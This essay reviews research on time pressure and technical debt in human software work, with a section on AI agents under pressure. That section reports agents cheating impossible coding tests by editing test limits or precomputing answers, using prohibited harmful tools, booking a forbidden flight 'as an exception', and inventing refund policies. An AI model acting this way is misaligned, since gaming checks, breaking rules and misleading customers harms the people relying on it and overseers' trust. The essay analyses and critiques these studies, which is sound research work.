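It isn't clear how much of this advantage comes from the deadline. Different people notice different defects, and each of the five starts fresh. The unhurried students may also have kept testing long after they had stopped finding much, because they didn't know when to stop. If the easiest defects turn up first, anyone who stops after two hours will have a high hourly rate, with or without a deadline. Mäntylä and Itkonen reply that five people who had all found the same easy defects would not have beaten one thorough tester by so much, though they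 concede that different defects may be easy for different people. They also cite an experiment on reading requirements documents without a deadline, in which two people who read for two hours each together found slightly fewer defects than one person who read for four. Dividing the hours among more people may therefore not be enough by itself to find more defects, at least for that task.

The two groups also came from different years, only one worked under supervision, and the unhurried students reported their own hours. The group result also leaves out the work of sorting the reports. About 73% of an unhurried tester's reports described a real defect, but only 42% of the pooled reports from five hurried testers described a real defect that nobody else in the group had already reported. Someone else has to read and discard the rest, which uses up part of the time saved in testing.

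The same approach might work for coding agents, with several short searches for faults instead of one long one, but none of these experiments tested that. The gain depends on the testers finding different faults, and repeated runs of one AI model may miss the same ones each time.

*Time Pressure* (Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues, 2014) used a tighter design. Its 54 students reviewed a set of software requirements for defects and wrote outline test cases for them, once under pressure and once without, although some attended only one session. The pressure came from a multiplier on the points for the exercise, which gave every student a reason to hurry, whatever their natural speed. The multiplier was 1.8 for a student who finished in five minutes and fell by 0.02 with each further minute, to 0.2 at 85 minutes.

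Under pressure, the students found 5.90 defects an hour, compared with 4.33 without it, and their test-case score per hour rose by 43%. In total, they found 4.32 defects under pressure and 4.77 without it, a difference that could easily be chance, and their test-case scores were almost identical. They did not report significantly more frustration. However, the sample was too small to rule out a moderate drop in the number of defects found, and the students were competing for a very small part of their course marks.

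The test-case score also did not measure how clearly students wrote their test cases, only which inputs, outputs and types of case they covered. Mäntylä and colleagues acknowledge that hurried students may have written less clearly, which could cause trouble for a junior colleague who later had to use the test cases. That would be a typical hidden shortcut of the kind that matters for technical debt, and this experiment could not have detected it.

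### Writing code is harder to speed up

People can choose to search faster, as a tester does by trying more features in an hour and looking at each one less carefully, but they may not be able to choose to solve a problem faster. In *The Effects of Task Complexity and Time Availability Limitations on Human Performance*, Topi, Valacich and Hoffer (2005) gave people different amounts of time to write database queries, which are short pieces of code that retrieve information. According to Kuutila and colleagues, participants with little time wrote fewer correct queries, and this effect was clear on simple tasks but less certain on complex ones. They did not write more correct queries per minute. Topi and colleagues explained that their participants "did not have good mechanisms for accelerating their work".

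Mäntylä and Itkonen attribute the conflict with their own result to the type of task. Testers try to find as many defects as possible, so each additional defect they find is useful, whereas a half-correct query is of little use. They place small programming tasks in the same category as queries. If they are right, the gains from hurried testing are weak evidence of what happens when people write code in a hurry.

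The source of the pressure may also matter. Topi and colleagues set time limits, while Mäntylä and colleagues rewarded speed and let people decide when to stop. With a fixed limit, fast workers may feel no pressure, and slow ones may give up. In an economic experiment that Mäntylä and colleagues describe, time limits made people's decisions worse, but payments that shrank over time made them decide faster without becoming less accurate. The difference between testing and query writing could therefore come partly from how each experiment created time pressure.

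Evidence from other programming tasks is thin. Mäntylä and colleagues mention an experiment with ten people in which pressure reduced programming time but increased the number of errors. A review by Kuutila and colleagues describes an experiment with 100 people doing short maintenance tasks. Pressure cut the time by 20% when the program had no documentation, but made no difference when it did. The review lists no measure of quality for that experiment, so some participants may have saved time by understanding the program less well.

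### The tally and the inverted U

Kuutila and colleagues' tally combines experiments like these with data from company projects. Most of the studies found that efficiency rose under pressure. Quality fell in nine studies and did not fall in three. This looks like strong evidence that people under time pressure work faster but produce lower-quality work. Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues (2020) summarise it that way in *What do we know about time pressure in software development?*, adding that pressure has negative effects on individuals.

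The count for quality is less decisive than it looks. Two of the three exceptions had p-values above 0.9, so they show no detectable change in either direction. The third was a simple correlation across company projects that did not control for other differences between them. Some of the nine are weak too. One has a p-value of 0.4, and the requirements review by Mäntylä and colleagues has a p-value of 0.342. All three exceptions also appear among the nine, because each study measured quality in more than one way or examined more than one kind of pressure.

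The tally contains only five experiments, and four of them found that people worked faster. Of those four, one concerned testing, one concerned reviewing requirements and writing test cases, and one concerned choosing software to buy. The fourth was the maintenance experiment that didn't measure quality. Only Topi and colleagues had people write code and measured both speed and correctness, and their participants didn't speed up. So these experiments give no good evidence that a deadline makes people write sound code faster.

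The inverted U is the hypothesis that some pressure improves performance and too much harms it. It comes from the Yerkes–Dodson law, an early twentieth-century idea in psychology about how performance varies with arousal. The hypothesis is plausible and could reconcile many conflicting results, but it can explain either result after the fact, because one can call the pressure moderate if it helped and excessive if it did harm. Mäntylä and colleagues think their students were probably near the best level of pressure, but they compared only two conditions, and finding a peak takes at least three. Basten and colleagues had four, but they varied how often deadlines were impossible, not how tight each one was.

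Both inverted U results in the tally come from company projects studied by the same researcher, Nan, with others. In the better documented study, of 66 projects, moderate budget pressure went with the shortest development times and the least effort. Schedule pressure showed no such curve, and projects took less time and effort as it increased. A survey of software teams found an inverted U between time pressure and how well team members worked together, but it disappeared where leaders were good at structuring and pacing the work. There may well be a best level of pressure, but these results are not enough to set a deadline.

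One experiment in the tally suggests that requiring people to justify their decisions in writing could limit the harm. Participants choosing software to buy searched for information best when they were short of time and had to justify their choice in writing. A written justification lets whoever judges the work inspect more than the result, which Austin's manager couldn't do.

### No one had to maintain the code

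Nearly all of these experiments used students, and the work lasted from less than an hour to about ten hours. Basten and colleagues argue that students near the end of their course are acceptable substitutes for professionals. Their argument is reasonable for a simple choice between two penalties, but less so for skilled work. In the 2014 experiment, students with work experience found slightly more defects under pressure and those without experience found fewer, though the difference was not statistically significant. Short sessions can't produce exhaustion, and students in a laboratory can't respond to an impossible deadline by working through the night, as some developers do.

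The largest omission in these experiments is the later effect of shortcuts. Basten and colleagues deducted the quality penalty in the same round as the shortcut, so their players never had to weigh a benefit now against repairs later, and nobody had to modify the web pages the players wrote. Mäntylä and his co-authors counted defects and test cases on the day. These experiments can show that pressure changes what people deliver, but not whether it leaves technical debt.

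Recent experiments on AI assistants can have the same gap. *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) observed 76 developers doing programming tasks with a fixed time limit, and notes that they weren't expected to write code fit for real use.

An experiment could measure the debt directly by giving one group of developers a tight deadline and another a loose one, then timing other developers as they extend the code without knowing which group wrote it. *Echoes of AI* (2025) describes itself as the first randomised trial of the maintainability of code written with AI assistance. It compared tools, but a similar trial could compare deadlines.

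## Experiments that put AI models under pressure

For a programmer, a deadline brings several things at once: too little time, a manager who wants the work, and a cost for being late. Researchers can apply these to an AI model separately, and they have used the word "pressure" for at least four different treatments:

- threatening or urgent wording, which changes the prompt but not the task
- a real clock, which cuts the model off or discards an answer that comes late
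- a price on computation, which makes every piece of reasoning use up something the model has to save
- a task that has no honest solution, which leaves a choice between admitting failure and cheating

Results for one treatment are weak evidence about the others. A threat doesn't reduce the time a model has to work, and a time limit can stop a model without having affected anything it wrote before then.

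### Threats in the prompt

In *Do Influence Tactics Matter?*, Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested how the wording of a prompt affects the code that AI models write. They started from a questionnaire that psychologists use to classify the ways people influence colleagues, such as flattery, offers of credit, appeals to policy and threats. They turned seven of these tactics into prompts and added a second version of the threat and a plain request for comparison, for nine conditions in total. Five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, worked on 1,055 contest-style Python puzzles from the benchmark LiveCodeBench and 485 real issues from SWE-bench. Repeated runs brought the total to about 180,000 outputs.

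In the plain prompt, the user only asks for a solution. In the threatening one, the user says the model must complete the task, that they will be watching, and that there will be "very negative consequences" unless the work meets the highest possible standard. In a second version of the threatening prompt, the user promises to review the work afterwards instead of watching.

On the puzzles, both threats lowered the share of correct solutions compared with the plain request (p = 0.002 and p = 0.03). Both also led to more low-severity warnings (p < 0.001 and p = 0.0004) from Bandit, a static analysis tool that looks for security weaknesses. The first threat also led to fewer comments in the code. The effects were small. The largest differences between prompts were about a quarter of a standard deviation for correctness and slightly more for security.

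Across all nine conditions, wording had no detectable overall effect on the two measures closest to technical debt, the maintainability index (p = 0.89) and PyLint results (p = 0.97). The maintainability index combines a program's length, complexity and comments into one score, and PyLint checks for errors and departures from coding conventions. On the SWE-bench issues, wording also had no detectable overall effect on correctness (p = 0.45) or security warnings (p = 0.60). The only difference there was that models wrote more lines of code after a threat than after the plain request (p = 0.0025).

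After a threat, the models' code failed the check more often, but its structure measured about the same with these tools. This is almost the reverse of a typical deadline shortcut, which passes the check. The tools may not detect structural differences reliably, since Deaconu and colleagues warn that such measures are noisy on short programs.

The paper describes its threatening prompts as urgent, but they name no deadline, and their demand for the highest possible standard is, if anything, a request to take more care. Deaconu and colleagues suggest that in text written by people, orders and threats tend to get brief, task-focused replies, and that models reproduce this pattern. This would explain the missing comments without assuming that the model feels fear, but it doesn't explain the longer code on SWE-bench.

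The five models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 32B, are also much less capable than the best models of 2026, and each wrote its answer in one go. A coding agent can test and revise its work, so it might fix many of the mistakes that followed threats in this experiment.

### A clock the model cannot see

A developer can look at a clock, but a language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and that process gives it no information about how many seconds have passed. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) tested whether models adapt to a deadline despite this.

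Two copies of a model played a hiring manager and a job candidate negotiating over salary, starting date and other terms. They had four, five or six minutes, and each message used up time as if spoken at 150 words a minute. When GPT-5.1 received the time limit only at the start, the pairs reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations. When each message also stated the seconds remaining, they reached a deal in 97 of 300. The offers were worth about the same in both conditions, but the agents accepted them far more often with the countdown.

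The model could negotiate under a limit on turns. When the researchers set one instead of a time limit, at least 98% of the pairs reached an agreement, even with only five turns.

In a later round, the researchers tested whether the countdown worked only because it repeatedly mentioned the deadline. They restated the original limit at every turn without saying how much of it remained. The table shows the share of negotiations that ended in a deal.

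| Model | Limit stated once | Original limit repeated every turn | Countdown every turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 47% | 68% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2% | 7% | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 16% | 28% |

Repeating the limit helped two models a little and the third not at all. Telling the models to estimate the elapsed time before each move had even less consistent results. It raised GPT-5.1's rate from 2% to 36%, a better result than the countdown gave, but GPT-5 mini did slightly worse with it.

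GPT-5.1 did best in the original experiment when it was given a short note at every turn that the deadline was approaching and that it should act with urgency. The note didn't specify how much time was left, and it appeared from the beginning, when most of the time remained. GPT-5.1 was therefore responding to the note whether or not time was short. Because an exact countdown helped less than this vague instruction, Sehgal and colleagues infer that the difficulty lies partly in changing strategy to suit a known amount of time.

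The finding is less general than these figures suggest. Only five of ten model configurations gained significantly from the countdown, and some almost never reached a deal in any condition. The experiment also doesn't show whether deadlines make models do worse work, because accepting a decent offer before time runs out is good judgement rather than a shortcut. It measures only whether models notice a deadline.

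Coding agents have an advantage over these negotiators, because an agent that can run commands can read the computer's clock. Even so, a short limit seems to leave their work unfinished more than it makes them hurry. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) had three coding agents write tests, including stand-ins for the parts of a program that a test leaves out, with limits from 60 to 600 seconds. At 60 seconds, the average success rate when the tests ran was only 10.5% in Java and 5.5% in Python. The paper attributes many of these failures to agents running out of time before they finished writing, running and repairing the tests. Success rates rose sharply at 600 seconds, but some agents stopped well before the limit. One of them, mini-SWE-agent, produced hardly any more text in Python than it had under shorter limits, and produced less in Java.

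A person given one hour for three hours' work will usually hand in something that looks complete. If a time limit stops an agent halfway, though, the failure is obvious, which is safer in terms of technical debt.

Tests on newer models support the same conclusion. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) had Claude Haiku 5.5 decide whether to accept or reject samples in a simulated laboratory. If an answer came late, the system rejected the sample. The model answered either directly or after written reasoning, which the paper calls thinking. Accepting a good sample earned about 1 point, accepting a bad one lost about 1, and rejecting earned almost nothing.

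The researchers collected answers under a stated limit of 60 seconds and applied a 2.1-second limit afterwards, so the shorter limit could not have made the model hurry. When the model used thinking, the answers that met the shorter limit improved on automatic rejection by about 0.05 points on average, while those that missed it would have improved on it by 0.25. Answers with more than 400 tokens of thinking would have gained 0.53, but none arrived in time. The limit reduced the benefit of thinking by discarding the most carefully reasoned answers. In a separate study, the prompts stated the real deadline, and short deadlines still removed nearly all the advantage of thinking. Barazandeh and colleagues detected no such effect for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which already decided well without thinking.

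The same paper has some evidence on whether a current model can work out that time is short. In one study, the prompt listed how long each action would take and when work had to stop, but the deadline wasn't enforced. The model could ask for more measurements even though there wasn't enough time for any. With thinking turned off, Haiku 5.5 often asked for more work when it should have accepted the sample, and this mistake accounted for about 70% of its losses. Turning thinking on reduced the losses from this mistake by about three-quarters. So the model could do the time calculation when the prompt supplied the numbers and it was allowed to think.

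### A price on thinking

Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* describes an experiment by Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School. Twenty AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, each managed a simulated vending machine business for a year with the goal of maximising profit. They started with $500 and had to find suppliers, set prices and deal with complaints. Each paid $2 a day to operate plus a fee for the tokens it used, so long deliberation reduced its profit.

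In the models' reasoning logs, the agents at first weighed refund requests carefully but later dismissed most of them, often without reviewing them. Soltes says the agents came to treat thinking about a refund as a burden in itself. He compares this to the short-sighted behaviour of people under similar constraints.

The agent's situation resembles a hurried developer's in some ways. The agent has to pay now to examine a request, the customer bears the harm if it doesn't, and the skipped review doesn't appear in the agent's accounts. But the experiment can't show how much the token fee mattered, because an agent that ignores a refund request saves the fee for reading it and also keeps the customer's money. An agent with free computation might have done the same. Some agents refused refunds by inventing company policies, which takes more thought than granting the refund. To isolate the fee's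 effect, someone would have to run the same business at several token fees, preferably with a task in which skipping the work brings no other profit.

A case from programming itself is less clear-cut. In April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, a director in chipmaker AMD's AI group, published an audit of nearly 7,000 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Fortune (2026), she concluded that it had become "lazy", breaking off its reasoning early and choosing the easiest or fastest action over the best one. Anthropic blamed a range of programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise.

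A push for concision works rather like a price on tokens, and the reported result was the kind of shortcut that leaves technical debt. But several things had gone wrong at once, so the audit doesn't show that the push for concision caused the change. It does show that the word "lazy" can mislead, because it would suggest tiredness or boredom in a colleague, whereas the model's behavior was explained by decisions and errors at the company that ran it.

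### Tasks with no honest solution

The strongest effects come from tasks that an agent cannot complete honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) altered the tests in coding benchmarks so that agents could pass them only by cheating. On one set based on SWE-bench, GPT-5 cheated 54.0% of the time, even though the researchers had refined their prompts to minimise cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, but among Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

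A student experiment varied whether a task was possible and what threats the agents received. Four agents had to write a Python program that sorted lists of up to 10,000 numbers within a time limit. The limit applied to the program's running time, not to the agent's work, and the students tightened it until no program could meet it without cheating. They combined each of four limits with no threat, a threat of restricted autonomy, or a threat of replacement. They also either banned changes to the tests or said nothing about them.

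No agent cheated at the two achievable limits, whatever the threat. At the two impossible ones, GPT-5 mini cheated in all twelve runs, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in ten each, and Llama 4 Maverick in two. Some agents raised the limit in the test file. Others stored the sorted lists in advance, or returned an object that did the sorting only when the test read the result.

Threats made no difference to GPT-5 mini and seemed to matter somewhat for the other three models. The students then removed dramatic language and hints such as "be creative" from the prompts. Claude Opus 4's cheating fell from ten of 24 runs to one of 36, while Gemini 2.5 Pro again cheated ten times. The students ran each condition only once per model, so the evidence for a difference between possible and impossible limits is much stronger than the evidence for the effect of any particular threat.

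*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) covered more dangerous shortcuts. Twelve models each worked through 979 scenarios in areas such as cybersecurity and chemical security. In every scenario, the agent had two tools that supposedly did the same job, one safe and one harmful. The instructions prohibited the harmful tool and explained what damage it would do. The safe tool always returned an error, and the agent learned that the fault was in the system behind the tool. The researchers then sent up to twelve increasingly intense messages from increasingly senior people. Each series concerned a deadline, money, scarce resources, a threat to the agent, an offer of more power, or weak oversight.

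On average, models used the harmful tool in 18.6% of scenarios before any of these messages and in 46.9% by the end. The rate rose from 2.2% to 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 and from 3.7% to 77.8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. When asked whether they were allowed to use the harmful tool, models answered no in more than 99% of scenarios, so ignorance of the rule doesn't explain the results.

The rise from 18.6% to 46.9% is weaker evidence about pressure than it appears. The safe tool fails from the start, so the lower figure already includes the effect of an impossible task. The higher figure counts any use of the harmful tool over the whole run, which gives an agent as many as 156 opportunities instead of twelve. If the messages had no effect, but an agent that had not yet used the harmful tool had a 3.5% chance of using it in each of the twelve later rounds, repetition alone would raise the total from 18.6%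 to about 47%. A fair comparison would send twelve neutral messages asking the agent to continue, but *PropensityBench* has no such condition.

The messages probably had some effect. More than 90% of GPT-4o's uses of the harmful tool came immediately after a message, and its rate of harmful tool use rose from 4.7% to 46.1%. But all six kinds of message increased harmful choices, including offers of more power, so the results are not specific to time pressure. The deadline messages also didn't impose an actual time limit.

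Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, try to distinguish between pressure that comes from wording and pressure that arises when an agent cannot both reach its goal and obey its rules. They stress that the second kind is a feature of the situation, not a psychological state of the model. In one case, an agent has to get a traveller to Tokyo by nine in the morning without using a flight. It finds that the fastest train arrives five hours late and books a flight "as an exception".

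Researchers tested five models on travel planning, web tasks, tool use and a medical scenario, and measured how many rules the agents kept and how often they reached the goal. Agents got credit for reaching the goal even if they broke a rule to do so. They also got credit if the task was impossible and they refused it with a good explanation.

| Model | Rules kept, low pressure | Rules kept, high pressure | Goals reached, low pressure | Goals reached, high pressure |
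|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% | 32.2% | 13.1% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% | 32.8% | 12.2% | 11.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 43.1% | 39.7% | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | 66.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | 60.9% | 69.0% |

Jiang and Tang conclude that agents strategically give up safety to succeed. GPT-4o fits that description, and Llama might. The other three models broke more rules and reached fewer goals, which looks more like a general decline in performance than a trade of safety for success.

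Urgent wording also affected the result of the Tokyo task. When the researchers removed it, the agent met the same dead end but refused to book the flight. Impossibility alone was not enough to make this agent break the rules, whereas GPT-5 mini cheated in the sorting experiment with or without a threat. Asking GPT-4o to check its own plan for violations did not help, and its score for keeping rules fell slightly further, by 18.0 points instead of 16.6. Shielding the part of the agent that plans from urgent messages and failed attempts reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's fall from 22.4 points to 12.5, but barely helped GPT-4o.

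All the models in these four experiments date from 2025 or earlier. Claude models improved in *ImpossibleBench*, so the rates may be a poor guide to agents of late 2026.

### Pressure without fatigue or a career

A model doesn't tire from one task to the next as an overworked team does, but the record of its current task keeps getting longer. When Jiang and Tang extended a travel-planning task beyond fifty steps without any correction, agents failed to meet more of their constraints, especially those the user had stated explicitly. This resembles tiredness, but changing the deadline wouldn't fix it, while a fresh start with a short summary should do so immediately.

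A model has no career, and a threat to replace it is more text in the prompt. Models may respond to the threat as they would to any other cue about what kind of text comes next. In the sorting experiment, Claude Opus 4 sometimes wrote that the threat was probably part of a test. None of these experiments varied the penalties that models face in training.

The impossible task is therefore the closest match to the pressure on human developers, or at least to Austin's unrealistic deadlines, and the comparison doesn't depend on fatigue or fear. But it covers only the extreme case, because cheating a test is cruder than leaving a tangled function behind.

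Charging an agent for computation is the more promising comparison for more ordinary haste, because it gives the agent a reason to skip work that nobody will check. The evidence for this comes from one simulated shop and one audit whose findings have several possible causes. None of these experiments had anyone extend code that an agent had written under a tight budget, so it is unknown whether such a budget produces technical debt.

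A human team given a later deadline will probably use the extra time. But the results on clocks suggest that a higher time limit helps an agent only if the old limit was cutting its work short, so an agent that stops with most of its time unused would gain nothing.

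## What the records of human projects show

Nobody had to maintain the code written in the laboratory experiments. Project records can fill this gap because a repository keeps every version of the code, often for more than ten years. Their weakness is that no researcher set the deadlines.

### Debt in the weeks before a release

Edbert and colleagues studied eight open-source projects that release on a regular schedule. They ran SonarQube, a static analysis tool, on each day's last version of the code, covering about 12,300 commits (saved sets of changes) and 371 releases. SonarQube estimates the minutes needed to fix all the code smells it finds. The researchers plotted how fast this estimate rose or fell each day and classified the shape of the curve between consecutive releases. In a "valley", the growth of debt slows and then speeds up again before the release, while in a "hill" it speeds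 up and then slows.

The last column of the table adds together all the shapes that end with debt growing faster.

| Project | Age in months | Contributors | Releases | Most common shape | Intervals ending with faster growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home Assistant | 137 | 4,021 | monthly | valley (56%) | 69% |
| GitLab | 161 | 6,976 | monthly | valley (50%) | 61% |
| Ansible | 156 | 5,566 | twice a year | valley (50%) | 50% |
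| Kubernetes | 129 | 3,757 | three a year | hill (74%) | 11% |
| Django | 237 | 2,614 | monthly | hill (43%) | 41% |
| Jenkins | 221 | 795 | weekly | constant (43%) | 30% |
| Eclipse | 288 | 180 | quarterly | irregular (48%) | 24% |
| Go | 639 | 2,168 | twice a year | double hill (28%) | 22% |

Edbert and colleagues conclude that debt tended to build up before releases in the first four projects but not in the other four. The evidence for two of the first four is thin. Kubernetes is in the first group only because its hills peaked shortly before the release, whereas Django's peaked in the middle of the interval. Ansible's percentages imply only six intervals, so half is three. The researchers judged the shapes by eye and chose not to use statistical tests. In a valley, debt also grows relatively fast just after the previous release, when pressure should be lowest.

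The two groups differ in age and in number of contributors. Edbert and colleagues suggest that mature projects put more effort into repaying debt, and that large groups have more trouble combining their work before a release. The age listed for Go can't be right, since it would mean the project began in the early 1970s. Google released Go in 2009, which makes it about 180 months old, still older than any project in the first group. But age and number of contributors divide these projects the same way, so we can't tell from the data which matters, if either does. A characteristic unrelated to debt would also split eight projects perfectly into these two groups about once in 35 tries. The release schedule doesn't explain the difference, because Home Assistant, GitLab and Django all release monthly.

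Debt could also grow faster before a release simply because people add more code. Edbert and colleagues didn't adjust for the size of the code, arguing that ratios can mislead in this kind of analysis. The number of commits peaked in the week before 53% of Home Assistant's deadlines and 63% of GitLab's. The number of changed lines peaked in that week for only 16% and 29% of deadlines, which suggests that volume isn't the whole explanation. Settling this would require comparing debt and added code release by release.

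New problem reports surged after 85% of Home Assistant's release deadlines and 56% of Kubernetes's. Some of these reports may concern faults that hurried developers left behind, but a new version also gives users new things to report. In Kubernetes, requests for clean-up work peaked after 59% of deadlines, which would fit a team that postpones repairs until after the release.

Edbert and colleagues found no evidence that the deadlines caused the debt. However, a regular release date is a weak proxy for schedule pressure, since a contributor who misses this month's release can probably wait for the next. The study may therefore be weak evidence about developers who face a date they cannot meet.

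SonarQube's estimate can include false alarms, and it covers only debt in the code, not in the system's design. It also measures only the principal and leaves out interest, which depends on how often developers change the code.

### Defects in company projects

The review by Kuutila and colleagues describes a case of debt that a static analysis tool could miss. At a telecom company, budget pressure prevented a proper company-wide fix for a technical problem. At least twelve teams each applied the same cheap patch instead, to protect their own budgets. The tool might find nothing wrong with any single patch, because the waste comes from maintaining the same patch in at least twelve teams.

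Companies also keep records of defects, but these provide conflicting evidence about the effect of pressure. The review describes a study by Cataldo of projects with developers in several locations. In his statistical model, the expected number of defects was 47.1% higher at the highest level of time pressure than at the lowest, and time pressure was the most important source of errors in the study. However, Cataldo measured time pressure by how many tasks people were working on at once. A developer with five tasks and generous deadlines would score high, and could make mistakes from switching between tasks. The 47.1% figure also compares the extremes, so the difference between typical workloads would be smaller.

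Cataldo and Herbsleb examined a system with 1.5 million lines of code and 1,195 features. Each extra week spent on a feature was associated with a 0.8% lower likelihood that it would fail when developers integrated it with the rest of the system. That is a small benefit for a week's work, although a failed integration may be expensive.

Hale and colleagues compared a company's expedited projects with its normally scheduled ones and did not find more defects in the expedited projects (p = 0.4). The company was rated level 3 on CMMI, a five-level scale for how well an organisation defines and manages its development process. Such a process might protect quality by making it harder to skip reviews and tests. But a p-value of 0.4 doesn't show that the two groups were equal, and managers may have hidden a difference by expediting the projects that looked easiest or giving them to their best people.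 Selection could instead have exaggerated Cataldo's result, if the people with the most tasks had the hardest ones.

At another telecom company, an analysis of root causes attributed 40% of defects to time pressure. The share was 70% for defects in algorithms, where the code did its job incorrectly or inefficiently, and 17% for missing or wrong functions. This difference would fit with hurried developers taking less care where flaws are harder to notice, since an inefficient function is harder to notice than a missing one. However, the analysis relied on people's judgement after the event, and they may have blamed a tight schedule because it was convenient.

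### Debt that developers admit

Developers sometimes label their shortcuts in code comments, which gives researchers a record that doesn't depend on a tool's definition of bad code. Potdar and Shihab introduced the term self-admitted technical debt in 2014. *A Survey of Self-Admitted Technical Debt* (Sierra, Shihab and Kamei, 2019) reports that Potdar and Shihab extracted 101,762 comments from four large open-source systems, read them manually and identified 62 patterns that indicate such debt, including "hack", "fixme", "probably a bug" and "hope everything will work". Between 2.4% and 31% of files contained such an admission.

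Later researchers searched for the same patterns in other projects, but the method works poorly. Bavota and Russo applied it to 159 systems, and more than a quarter of the comments they checked were false positives. The patterns also miss many admissions that use other words. In one comparison, the patterns scored 0.123 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both false positives and missed admissions, while the best machine-learning method scored 0.737.

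Newer detectors can still make mistakes on unfamiliar projects. In *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software*, Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif (2026) used one that had scored 0.82 in earlier tests, but 44% of the 377 flagged comments they checked were not admissions of debt. In *Is Self-Admitted Technical Debt Tested?*, Yoshimoto, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) used a different detector, which was wrong about only 10 of 129 comments in three projects that were new to it. But 127 of the 649 cases they checked later were false positives.

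Developers admit technical debt in a few per cent of comments, subject to the error rates above. Yoshimoto and colleagues put the share at 3.4% in eight Java projects. Across 477 Python projects, Selvanayagam and colleagues found 3.2% in ordinary software, 4.1% in machine-learning software and 4.0% in software built around large language models. If the 44% error rate holds for all the comments flagged in that last group, the true share there is closer to 2.2%.

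Maldonado and Shihab sorted admissions of technical debt into five types: design, requirement, defect, documentation and test debt. Design debt made up 42% to 84% of admissions, depending on the project. In a typical example, a developer writes that a method is too complex and should be broken up. Requirement debt, meaning missing or incomplete features, made up 5% to 45%. Some admissions therefore describe remaining work more than poor quality. The boundaries between types are also uncertain, since Bavota and Russo classified only 13% of their sample as design debt and 30% as code debt.

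### Release dates and admissions

Potdar and Shihab found that developers did not admit more debt when a release was close, and the complexity of a change made no difference either. *Evidence is All We Need* (2024) cites two studies that tested whether admitted debt is linked to time pressure, and neither found evidence that it is. These results count against the simple story that developers under pressure knowingly write worse code and mark it for later.

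The comment counts don't refute the idea that developers take more shortcuts under deadline pressure, because the counts depend on both how many shortcuts developers take and how many they label. Suppose a team takes 20 shortcuts in an ordinary week and labels half of them. If it takes 40 in the week before a release but labels only a quarter, it writes ten comments in both weeks. Hurried developers may well write fewer comments. In a survey that Kuutila and colleagues describe, lack of time or budget was the most common reason people gave for not documenting why they had chosen a design. Nobody seems to have measured whether the share of shortcuts labeled falls before a release.

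Potdar and Shihab also found that experienced developers introduced most of the admitted debt. These developers may take on harder work, recognise a weak solution more often, or feel secure enough to admit to one, so the finding doesn't necessarily mean they write worse code. The third explanation would fit Austin's model, but the study can't distinguish between the three.

*Beyond the Code* (2020) asked developers why they had taken on debt that they recorded in an issue tracker, a shared list of problems and planned work. In 12 answers (44.5%), the reason was to speed up development. One developer wrote that the team had been confident it could fix the debt in the next release, and did. However, a team can want to ship early without facing an impossible deadline, and some of these choices look like the prudent borrowing that Cunningham had in mind.

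Nine other developers (33.3%) realised only afterwards that their design was poor, so an admission does not prove that its author knowingly took a shortcut. A comment added with the code is good evidence that the author knew of a problem at the time, but one added a year later may record a lesson learned since. In the comparison with AI agents, this timing could help separate deliberate debt from unnoticed debt.

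### How long admitted debt lasts

Estimates of how long these comments last range from weeks to years. In five Java projects that Maldonado and colleagues studied, developers eventually removed 40.5% to 90.6% of them, with median removal times of 18 to 172 days. Selvanayagam and colleagues report that developers removed about half of the comments in their study, with medians of 401 to 776 days across three groups of projects.

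Part of the gap comes from the method. A median based only on comments that disappeared leaves out the most persistent ones, while Selvanayagam and colleagues also accounted for comments still present at the end of the study. But the type of project seems to matter too. *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Scientific Software* (2026) counted only comments that disappeared, and still found medians above 490 days in some projects.

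Selvanayagam and colleagues also report that developers removed the first admission in less than 5% of files, and conclude that early debt becomes almost permanent. But their figures for ordinary software are inconsistent. They counted 14,805 admissions in 10,359 files, and developers had removed the first admission in only 432 of those files. Even if developers had removed every later admission, the total removed would be 4,878, or 33%, but the paper reports 55.8%. The paper must define removal differently for the two rates, so its claim about permanence is doubtful.

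The person who removes a comment admitting technical debt is often the one who wrote it. This was true of 63% of removals in Bavota and Russo's projects and 54.5% on average in Maldonado and colleagues'. Comments that someone else removed had lasted longer.

### Removing the comment and repairing the code

A comment can disappear without anyone repairing the code. Zampetti, Serebrenik and Di Penta (2018), in *Was Self-Admitted Technical Debt Removal a real Removal?*, looked at what happened to the surrounding method (a named block of code) in 1,691 removals from Maldonado and colleagues' five projects:

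| What happened when the comment disappeared | Removals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Developers deleted the whole class (a unit that groups methods) | 500 | 30% |
| Developers deleted the method | 236 | 14% |
| Developers left the method unchanged | 176 | 10% |
| Developers changed the method | 779 | 46% |

Developers changed the method in fewer than half of the removals, and some of those changes may have been unrelated to the debt. If the same share held in Bavota and Russo's 159 systems, where 57% of admissions disappeared, developers would have changed the relevant code for about a quarter of all admissions.

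Some of the other cases have explanations besides neglect. Deleting a class, for example, also removes its debt. Sometimes developers decide that a comment was wrong. In one project, a developer removed a comment about the need for a better way to sort some items, explaining that the existing order was reasonable. But only about 8% of removals had a commit message that mentioned the debt, so the reason is usually unknown.

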